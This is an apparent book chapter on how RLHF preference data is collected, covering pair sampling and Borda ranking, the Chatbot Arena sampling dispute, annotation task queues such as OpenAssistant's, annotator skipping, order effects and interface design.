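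Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit rewards also follow the Borda order. Both results assume a model flexible enough to score each response separately. A real reward model generalises across similar texts, so it will follow the Borda order only approximately.

The definition of the Borda count includes the distribution $\mu$, so more data cannot remove its influence. The exception is when all annotators have the same rewards $r^*$. Then $p(y\succ y')=\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))$, and setting $\hat r = r^*$ makes every bracket in the slope zero for any $\mu$. The Borda counts still change with $\mu$, but their order does not. Sampling then affects only how precisely the developer can estimate each reward.

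When annotators differ, $p$ is an average of several logistic curves, and usually no single set of rewards can reproduce it for every pair. The fit is therefore approximate, and it gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often.

### A reversal with three responses

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator. Type A assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and type B assigns 3, 9 and 4. The logistic function turns the differences into these probabilities:

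| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 beats response 2 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| Response 1 beats response 3 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |
| Response 2 beats response 3 | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 |

Response 1 narrowly loses to response 2 when annotators compare them directly, but it does better against response 3. Let $s$ be the share of draws that produce response 3, and let the other two responses split the rest equally. The gap between the Borda counts $B_1$ and $B_2$ is

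$$B_1 - B_2 \approx 0.0545\,s \;-\; 0.0042\cdot\frac{1-s}{2}$$

The first term is response 1's advantage against response 3, and the second is its disadvantage in direct comparisons with response 2. They balance when $s$ is about 3.7%. Response 2 ranks above response 1 when $s$ is 2% but below it when $s$ is 4%, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Response 3 ranks last in both cases.

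Every recorded probability equals the one in the population, so the preference displacement is zero for each pair. The skew appears only when the model fits all three comparisons to a single scale. If annotators compared only responses 1 and 2, the fitted gap would be about −0.01. If they compared each of the two only with response 3, the gap would be +0.22 in favour of response 1, which implies that it beats response 2 55% of the time, when it actually wins less than half the time.

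A third approach is to rank the responses by average reward. Responses 1, 2 and 3 average 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 comes first however the developer samples the pairs. Shirali and colleagues argue that average reward is the natural target for one model that serves everyone, but they acknowledge that choosing how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question. It is also difficult to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

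Borda count can also favour responses that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, one type of annotator loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so it ranks first.

These examples involve near-ties, so they show that reversals are possible but not how often they happen. Shirali and colleagues also analyzed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses and estimating rewards for groups of respondents. Moving away from equal sampling could change the Borda order in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. This suggests that modest changes can matter when groups disagree, but the rate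 for chatbot responses could be quite different from the rate for survey answers.

### Near-duplicate responses

A developer can change the pair-sampling distribution by accident, because language models often write nearly the same answer several times. Suppose that a pool of 100 answers contains 49 versions of response 1, 49 of response 2 and two of response 3, and that response 2 ranks first. Adding two more copies of response 3 raises its share to 3.9% and puts response 1 ahead. The ranking changes even though the new answers contain no information about people's preferences.

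Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness. They propose giving each response a weight $w(y)$ that reflects how distinctive it is, and minimising

$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The second term, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The weights come from treating each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. For example, if the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy is added beside one of the responses weighted 0.375, the copy and the original have a combined weight of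 0.42, and the other two weights barely change.

The team tested this on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance scored highest at first, but descriptions of art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-duplicates.

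That result comes from a single prompt with simulated people, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. Their theory also requires many comparisons of each pair, whereas real datasets often use each response only once, so they suggest grouping similar responses first. Even then, the weights depend on how the developer measures similarity and on which possible answers count as part of the space. The method therefore replaces an accidental distribution with one the developer chose, which is still an improvement because the developer can state and defend that choice.

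### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly such methods serve people in the worst case. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$. The number $\kappa$ measures how consistently people choose what they like, and is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a user picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 99% of the time.

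Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.3 at $\kappa=4.6$. Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO can do worse than this, but never worse than its square, about 5.5. With a KL limit, their worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$.

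The exponential case comes from a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model gives. Suppose that nearly all comparisons set response $a$ or $b$ against response $c$, which the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model then scores $a$ and $b$ mainly by how each did against $c$. The KL limit keeps $c$ rare, so the trained policy's output depends mostly on how $a$ scores relative to $b$, and the data contain few direct comparisons of the two. This is an argument for drawing candidates from the model the developer intends to train, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how much that would improve the bound.

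These bounds assume that the developer draws the two responses in a pair independently. If the choice of one depends on the other, each response is compared with its own set of alternatives. The function $F$ derived above is then no longer the same for every response, and the link to Borda count no longer holds. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then be unlimited. Negatively correlated sampling creates this dependence by design. The proof concerns specially constructed cases, so it does not show that Community Alignment suffers from the problem, but a developer who uses such sampling can't rely on the bounds for independent pairs.

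Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL limit. It doesn't give each response a fixed score. Its worst-case distortion matches the 2.3 figure no matter how the developer samples the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

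Chatbot Arena is an example of unequal sampling. The site chooses which two models answer each visitor's prompt, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons covering 243 models and accused the site of favouring a few large companies. They disclosed that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

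For each company, Singh and colleagues measured the largest share of a single day's Arena comparisons that included any one of its models. This was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller developer. They also counted 205 models that the site had effectively stopped showing without notice, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. The skew affects training data too, because companies receive the prompts sent to their models. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

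LMArena, as the operator then called itself, confirmed the unequal sampling but denied favouritism. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and new models more often to collect data on them faster. It objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the fine-tuning result is weak evidence about human votes. It also promised to mark retired models clearly.

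The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models. Arena said its critics had given a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, and it put the true share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from models that release only their weights. Together, the two groups make up 38.6% of the data, so most of this disagreement is about definitions.

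Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tested 27 unreleased variants before launching Llama 4. Their simulation suggested that publishing only the best of ten variants could add about 100 points to a score. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of model quality. Arena estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

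According to Arena's 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. The score calculation reweights comparisons so that these adjustments do not bias the result. In principle, this corrects for unequal rates, because if one pair appears ten times as often as another, each of its votes can count a tenth as much.

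But the weights do not determine which models should be on the list. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that adding copies of other models to public Arena data could raise a model by up to 15 places. The policy also applies the weights only to the leaderboard's scores, so a developer who trains on the raw votes has to correct for the sampling separately.

### Ties and rankings of three

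An even split between two responses can mean that annotators have no preference or that two groups strongly disagree. Offering a tie option helps distinguish these cases, as long as the developer keeps the ties in the data. Counting each tie as half a win for each response makes the two cases look identical again. In the three-response example, few annotators would call responses 1 and 2 a tie, so the 50–50 split would clearly come from disagreement. Tie labels still would not show which annotators share tastes.

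*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator when each person supplies only limited data, even with infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more responses can identify these types, even when the rankings are incomplete.

In the same example, type A usually ranks the responses 1, 3, 2, and type B usually ranks them 2, 3, 1. Under the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, these two orders would account for about 78% of all rankings. If everyone were nearly indifferent, each of the six possible orders would appear about a sixth of the time. Pairwise win rates look fairly even in both cases. Developers commonly break each ranking into separate pairs, which loses the difference between the two cases unless the records show which pairs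 came from the same person.

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They prove that the ranking by average reward cannot be recovered from anonymous comparisons, but that linking two judgements by the same person is enough to improve DPO's estimate. They also tested a version of HH-RLHF with three simulated types of annotator who preferred responses of different lengths. Ordinary reward learning matched the ranking by average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

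Unanimous labels are expensive because annotators of every type must judge each pair, and any pair they disagree on is discarded. Recording an anonymous identifier for each annotator and keeping complete rankings costs much less. Community Alignment does more in this respect than most datasets, with many conversations per annotator and at least ten annotators for each of more than 2,500 sets of responses.

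## How task queues decide who labels what

Once a developer has a prompt and some responses to compare, software usually chooses who will compare them. This software and its rules make up the task queue, which determines the task each annotator gets next and whether they can turn it down. Even if the developer hires a well-balanced group and every annotator answers honestly, the queue can create selection bias by having young annotators judge most of the coding prompts and older ones judge most of the medical prompts.

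In the formula for the probability of a record, the queue sets $p(a \mid x,y_1,y_2)$, the probability that annotator $a$ judges responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$. If this probability doesn't depend on the prompt or the responses, every topic gets the same mix of annotators, but in most queues it does depend on them at some point.

### Rules for handing out tasks

Managers using the commercial version of the labelling tool Label Studio can assign tasks to particular annotators by hand or have the software distribute them automatically, according to *Project settings* in HumanSignal's manual. The software can choose tasks by ID number, at random or by uncertainty.

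Random order is the safest choice because any annotator may get any task, so no group's taste becomes tied to one topic. The busiest annotators still have the most influence, however, unless the queue limits how many tasks each person can do. Potato's *Task Assignment*, the documentation for another labelling tool, describes such a limit, with defaults of five items per annotator and three labels per item.

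Other queues hand out the tasks that have waited longest first. Encord's *Task manager (Queue)* describes one on a commercial platform. Whoever is working when a batch reaches the front will judge it. If a developer uploads 5,000 coding prompts on Friday evening, the people who work weekends will judge most of them. If the budget runs out early, the most recent uploads get no labels.

Routing by skill or language is sometimes unavoidable, since nobody can judge a Thai poem without reading Thai. But it means that the labels on a topic come from one group of people. Suppose that doctors judge all the medical prompts and like cautious answers more than patients do. The reward model will learn to favour caution on medical questions, and the developer can't tell from the data whether medical questions call for caution or doctors just prefer it. To tell the two apart, the developer needs some patients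 to judge medical prompts and some doctors to judge other prompts.

Label Studio can order its queue by uncertainty, so that annotators first see the tasks on which a connected model is least confident. This skews the dataset's composition only if the team stops before labelling everything. HumanSignal's *How to Configure Task Assignment Settings for Optimal Workflow* describes another option that automatically adds annotators to tasks with low agreement. Disputed pairs then get more labels than clear ones, so they carry more weight in the reward model's loss unless the developer combines each pair's labels before training.

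Some queues let annotators choose their tasks. According to Encord's *Tasker (Annotator/Reviewer) Quickstart*, annotators can search, sort and filter the task list. People probably choose subjects they know or care about, so those with strong views on abortion might judge more than their share of prompts about it. They may also look for quick work. HumanSignal warns that annotators who go through a queue looking for the easiest tasks can lock many of the others. Its software reserves a task for whoever opens it, for a day by default, so other annotators may have nothing to do.

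A reservation that is too short can leave a task with too many labels. In HumanSignal's example, a task needs two annotators and takes each of them 15 minutes, but the reservation lasts only ten, so a third person can start the task and add a third label. Slow tasks, such as comparisons of long responses, would therefore collect extra labels unless the developer turns on a strict limit.

### What happens when annotators skip tasks

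Skipping a task is useful when an annotator can't judge a response, because a guess adds noise. But people also skip tasks that bore or upset them, and some groups may do so more than others.

Take an invented example with two equally large groups of annotators. One prefers a certain response 80% of the time, and the other 30% of the time. If everyone answers every task, the response wins 55% of comparisons. Now suppose that the second group skips half of its tasks, regardless of which response its members would have chosen. The recorded share becomes

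$$\frac{0.5(1)(0.80)+0.5(0.5)(0.30)}{0.5(1)+0.5(0.5)}=\frac{0.475}{0.75}\approx 0.63$$

The response now wins 63% of comparisons, a preference displacement of about 0.35, even though nobody has changed their mind. The bias depends on the difference between the groups' skip rates. If both groups skipped half their tasks, the share would stay at 55% and the developer would lose only time.

The effect on the finished dataset also depends on what the software does with a skipped task. HumanSignal offers three settings. Suppose that the developer has 1,000 tasks, each needing one label, and that the software assigns them at random:

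| Skipped tasks | Labels collected | Wins for the response | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the same annotator | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| Go to another annotator | 1,000 | 633 | 63% |
| Are ignored | 750 | 475 | 63% |

The first setting removes the bias only if annotators stay until the skipped tasks return and then answer them with the same care. Under the second setting, the first group supplies two-thirds of the labels. The developer gets all 1,000 labels and may see no sign of a problem. According to Label Studio's *Skipping tasks*, the tool's free version also works this way, and a task remains incomplete only if everyone skips it.

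The third setting is the most misleading because, when a task needs only one label, the software marks a skipped task as "Completed" and never shows it to another annotator. The project's dashboard can therefore show 100% progress when a quarter of the judgements are missing.

If the developer knows who skipped, it can count each of the second group's answers twice, which brings the share back to 55%. This correction works only if the skipped tasks resemble the answered ones. If members of the second group skip only when they would have rejected the response, then of every 100 tasks offered to them, 30 produce a win, 20 produce a loss and 50 are skipped. The overall share rises to 73%, and doubling the group's weight only brings it down to 70%. HumanSignal lets developers require a comment with every skip, which would give some indication of why people skip.

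### OpenAssistant's queue

The best-documented public example of a task queue comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project run by LAION. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and ranked the replies. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) published the rules and settings in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, along with the first dataset. The project has since ended. LAION describes the second dataset, whose data end in November 2023, as the final one.

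The project stored conversations as trees. An opening prompt is the root, and each message can have several replies, so one tree contains many possible conversations. Volunteers built the trees one step at a time through five types of task:

- writing an opening prompt
- replying as the assistant
- replying as the person talking to the assistant
- labelling a message for spam, rule violations and quality
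- ranking several replies to the same message

A volunteer could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted towards what the project needed at the time. For example, each reply needed three reviews, and messages with fewer than two replies had priority when the site handed out writing tasks. The weighting kept the work balanced, but it also meant that a volunteer's task depended partly on when they logged in. Volunteers who chose their own tasks bypassed the weighting.

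Writing prompts was so popular that the project had to put new prompts into a pool and draw some at random to become conversations. Once a language had more than 1,000 prompts waiting, the site stopped asking for new ones in that language. That limit can't have applied throughout collection, because the first dataset has more than 35,000 waiting prompts across 35 languages. Kilcher and colleagues note that the settings changed during collection.

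Volunteers first reviewed each prompt that won the lottery, and the site abandoned the tree if they judged the prompt to be spam or unsuitable. Otherwise the tree entered a growing state, in which volunteers added, labelled and ranked messages until it reached its target size, which was nine messages under the published settings. A moderator could halt a tree at any point, and the site halted one automatically if more than 25 users skipped the task of replying to a message in it. Enough skips could therefore end a whole conversation, even if a few volunteers wanted to continue it, whereas skipping in the invented example above removed one group's opinion.

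Volunteers earned points for their work, and an assistant reply earned more than a prompt. Many of the points for a reply came later, if other users ranked it highly, and volunteers could lose points if others voted their replies down or labelled them as spam. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards showed the totals. Moderators had a separate "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had. The points probably encouraged care, but they also rewarded volume and gave people a reason to write what other users already liked.

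### Who and what ended up in the data

The first OpenAssistant dataset contains 66,497 trees, of which 10,968 (16%) were complete. Another 52,159 (78%) were single prompts still waiting to be drawn in the lottery. Since the draw was random, this backlog alone doesn't mean that the completed trees favour some topics over others.

The later stages were less neutral, as the language counts in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* make clear. By November 2023 the project had 70,642 trees, with 13,854 complete and 44,550 in the lottery. Languages differed enormously in how many of their messages belonged to completed trees:

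| Language | Messages in all trees | Messages in completed trees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 15,990 | 13,935 | 87% |
| English | 85,115 | 64,513 | 76% |
| Spanish | 47,513 | 28,199 | 59% |
| Korean | 1,635 | 24 | 1.5% |
| Swedish | 763 | 1 | 0.1% |

Completing a single tree could take several dozen tasks, and the smaller language communities probably had too few active volunteers to finish many. Kilcher and colleagues recommend using the completed trees for most purposes. A developer who followed that advice with the second release would train on almost no Korean or Swedish, because most of what volunteers wrote in those languages was in trees that didn't meet the rule for completion.

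The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. They warn that this probably over-represents those users' values and interests. The project limited each person's influence on the ranking of a single message by requiring three rankings and merging them, but the same person could still rank thousands of messages. The merging method accepts the strongest majority preferences first and drops any that contradict those already accepted.

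Kilcher and colleagues also say that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male, with a median age of 26. The figures come from a survey of 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, recruited through the project's Discord channel. Active contributors were more likely to answer, so the survey poorly represents everyone who signed up, though it may better represent the people who produced most of the data.

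The released data include some information on skipping. The data card by OpenAssistant (2023) lists a field called "emojis", which counts each message's thumbs up and thumbs down, as well as how often users skipped replying to it, labelling it or ranking its replies. One Spanish prompt about Piaget's stages of child development has 14 skipped replies. An English prompt about monopsony, a market with a single buyer, has one skipped reply and four skipped rankings. Some skips were desirable, since the guidelines told volunteers to skip a reply if they couldn't work out whether it was valid.

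These counts show which messages people skipped, but not who skipped them or how many people saw them. The correction in the invented example requires a skip rate for each group, which nobody can calculate from these counts.

These figures describe the composition of the dataset and don't show whether its imbalances changed the models trained on it. Kilcher and colleagues call for more research on the effect of uneven contributions. They compared their models with the untuned originals and with ChatGPT, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the queue. In a preliminary test of political leanings, a model trained on OpenAssistant data gave more balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT, but the two models differ in too many ways for this result to be strong evidence about the volunteers.

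No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on these data with and without a limit per contributor. Researchers could run this experiment on the written messages, because each one has an anonymous author ID. The rankings are harder to study because the dataset includes only the merged result.

### Picking tasks from a dashboard at OpenAI

In September 2026 Cox used leaked documents to describe the queue behind Project Lily, OpenAI's programme for rating replies to real ChatGPT prompts. Hundreds of contractors choose their tasks from a dashboard. For each task, the contractor sees the prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier requests to the chatbot. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and other documents show contractors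 training the chatbot to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Contractors also have instructions to escalate some sensitive prompts, which a later section covers.

Because the contractors choose a task before they see the prompt, how much they self-select depends on what the dashboard shows. They can choose topics they like if it names the subject, but their choice is close to random if it shows little more than a task number. Being able to leave a task after reading the prompt would also let them self-select, since it would work like skipping. Outsiders can't estimate any of these effects without a record of which tasks each contractor was offered, chose and abandoned.

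### How one task affects the next

A queue also sets the order in which each annotator sees tasks, and earlier judgements can influence later ones. In a contrast effect, a mediocre poem seems better after a terrible one. With anchoring, annotators give a score closer to their previous one than they otherwise would. Fatigue develops more slowly, making annotators less attentive over a session.

Order can matter even within a single task. Beck and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. According to *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they marked as offensive changed little, from 35.4% to 33.8%. The difference for hate speech is about 0.30 in log-odds, nearly as large as the displacement in the skipping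 example. Because both questions were about the same tweet, the result doesn't show how one task affects the next.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear effects between consecutive items in three datasets. After giving an item one label, an annotator could be more or less likely to give the next item the same label. A low-quality item could raise or lower the next item's score. One possible reason for switching labels is the gambler's fallacy: someone who expects equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers may feel, after three "true" answers in a row, that a "false" one is due. Because the effects run in both directions, a developer can't remove them with one fixed adjustment.

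The study measured how closely each answer correlated with the ones before it. This correlation alone can't separate anchoring from fatigue, because an annotator whose standards slip gradually will also give similar scores to neighbouring items. A better test of fatigue would show the same pair to some annotators early in their sessions and to others late in theirs.

Comparisons may be less vulnerable than scores. If a bad poem makes an annotator more generous, both responses in the next pair should benefit, so the choice between them should change little. But an earlier task could change what the annotator looks for. For instance, after seeing an embarrassing factual error in one response, they might check facts more closely in the next pair and care less about tone.

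Preferences also vary for reasons unrelated to order. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, asked ten participants to judge the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Assuming no ties and equally difficult pairs, that is the rate we would expect if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that the queue doesn't cause every change of mind. Slight preferences were especially inconsistent, so the researchers used only strong preferences to test models.

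Queue order determines whether sequence effects become random error or bias. If each annotator gets the tasks in a different random order, a given pair follows different tasks for different people, and most of the effects average out as the number of annotators grows. They don't average out if everyone sees the tasks in the same order, because each pair then follows the same task every time, which biases all annotators in the same way. Ordering tasks by ID number gives annotators nearly the same order, which is another reason to prefer random order.

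## What the annotation interface does to judgements

Once the queue has assigned a pair of responses, the annotator reads instructions, views the pair on a screen and answers in whatever form the software allows. The design of each step can change the answer, which is a form of measurement bias. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that technical reports often justify these design choices only partially, implicitly or not at all.

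### Instructions

Instructions define what counts as a better response, and annotators fill any gaps with their own interpretations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their interpretation consistently, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal that their interpretations differ.

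More specific criteria reduce this variation, but they also direct people's attention. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group first checked the same responses for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes and repetition, and then gave an overall score. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to nearly every type of error. The top model also changed, from Falcon 40B without the checklist (3.79, against 3.76 for MPT 30B) to MPT 30B with it (3.77, against 3.66 for Falcon 40B). These gaps are small and the two groups contained different people, so this change could be due to chance.

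Annotators may not judge each criterion separately, even when they have a checklist. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses that were written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements. Annotators still marked them as less factual, probably because a bad first impression affected their judgement on every criterion.

### How much to show on one screen

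The largest experiment on screen layout here comes from research on hate speech. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in every layout, with these results:

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
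| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people can leave a box unticked without thinking about it but have to give an answer on a separate screen. For each category, the highest and lowest figures differ by about 0.3 in log-odds.

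The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout and tested every version on labels from all five. The layout had a modest effect on the trained models. For offensive language, the version trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2–80.2% for the others.

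Developers collecting preference data must also decide whether to show responses one at a time or side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators, who judged the same translations in several formats. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw one translation at a time and 68% if they saw both. For English to German, the figures were 45% and 79%.

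Agreement between translators improved less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for the first language pair and from 0.23 to 0.36 for the second. In a third format, translators chose the better translation without marking errors. Their agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs, and this format cost about two-thirds as much as marking errors in one translation at a time.

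Showing more than two responses can save more time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had translators mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score each translation out of 100, with one to four translations shown at once. Showing three instead of one cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two translators' scores from 20 points to 17. Adding a fourth improved neither further.

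However, the translators marked fewer errors with three translations on screen (1.5 per passage, down from 1.9), so they may have saved some of that time by checking less carefully. The ranking also shifted slightly, with the human translation rising from fifth of ten to third. A stronger translation on the same screen slightly lowered the scores of the others, though Zouhar and colleagues consider the practical effect negligible.

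### Left and right

People can favour an option because of its position without knowing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

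Recent experiments with text have found much weaker effects. Zouhar and colleagues saw very little difference in scores between screen positions. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course compared 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The annotators chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. This gap probably reflects the quality of the responses rather than position bias, because the same annotators also rated the first responses higher when they saw each one alone.

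Randomising the order of the responses removes most of any position bias. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one response, and that position bias makes people choose the left one 60% of the time when two responses are equally good. The preferred response wins 78% of comparisons if it is always on the left and 61% if it is always on the right. Randomising the side gives 69%, a preference displacement of only −0.03, compared with +0.41 when it is always on the left. The risk comes from a fixed layout, such as one that always shows a new model's answer on the same side.

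### Style, formatting and length

Checking facts takes effort, so annotators may rely on easier signs of quality, such as a confident tone. To test this, Hosking and colleagues told several models to answer in different tones and hid those instructions from the annotators. They asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors, using Google or Wikipedia if necessary, and checked a sample of the responses themselves:

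| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As responses became more assertive, crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each tone, so the rise they found, from 20.3% to 24.6%, could be chance. Even so, crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

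The evidence on whether annotators prefer longer responses is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that they did, until repetition became a problem. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses. Responses in that study were limited to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which left less room for length to affect annotators' choices.

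The interface affects judgements of formatting more directly, because it can show either bold text and bullet points or the raw symbols behind them. If annotators see the raw symbols but users will see the formatted text, the dataset records judgements of a version users never see. A later section explains how reward models can learn to favour formatting for its own sake.

### Ratings or choices

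Annotators can rate each response separately or choose between two. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers then checked which response in each pair had the higher rating.

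The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, but most disagreements were partial. In about 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods chose opposite winners in only 14.2%.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators judged the same pairs by rating and by choosing, at different times. For about 12% of pairs, an annotator rated one response higher but chose the other. When two people judged the same pair by choosing, they picked opposite winners 19% of the time, so changing the annotator made more difference than changing the method. Some of the 12% is probably ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their minds when they repeat a task in the same format.

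Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost equal agreement between annotators with choices and with ratings, although developers often assume that choices are more reliable. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement were the same in both methods. A developer who discards "ambiguous" pairs would therefore keep a different dataset depending on the method.

The feedback method also affects which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, with GPT-3.5 supplying both kinds of label. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, then asked people to evaluate the selected responses against those of an OpenAI model. When people made choices, the choice-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings,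 the choice-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained one by 5.0. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement.

The number of points on a scale matters because a coarse scale creates ties. Bansal and colleagues' annotators gave about 80% of responses more than 4 out of 7, which left little room to separate good responses from very good ones. A finer scale helps only if people agree on what its points mean. Zouhar and colleagues introduced a scale with steps of 5%, written descriptions of each range and a detailed tutorial. The average gap between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, while the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds. They made these changes together, so the scale may not explain all of the improvement in agreement.

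### Ties and "cannot judge"

If the software offers only two buttons, one for each response, annotators with no preference still have to press one. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators have no preference between two poems, and 70% of the other 60 prefer the rhyming one. If the 40 choose at random, the rhyming poem's share of the votes falls from 70% to about 62%. If they all choose the longer poem and that happens to be the rhyming one, its share rises to 82%.

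Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research on this problem. In one study of public opinion, people's answers to the same political questions months apart were only weakly related. Other surveys produced very different results once they offered an "I don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract political question. But annotators also have to judge political neutrality, emotional support and other matters on which they may have no settled view.

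"Equal" and "cannot judge" should be separate buttons. An annotator who finds two proofs equally clear gives useful information, but one who can't follow either proof doesn't. Both options reduce the number of training pairs. Bansal and colleagues' annotators called 31% of pairs equal, and standard reward-model training can't use those pairs unless the developer adapts the loss. As a compromise, *PATS* (2026), a study of AI tutors, offered teachers a "No Preference" button but discouraged them from using it unless they couldn't decide.

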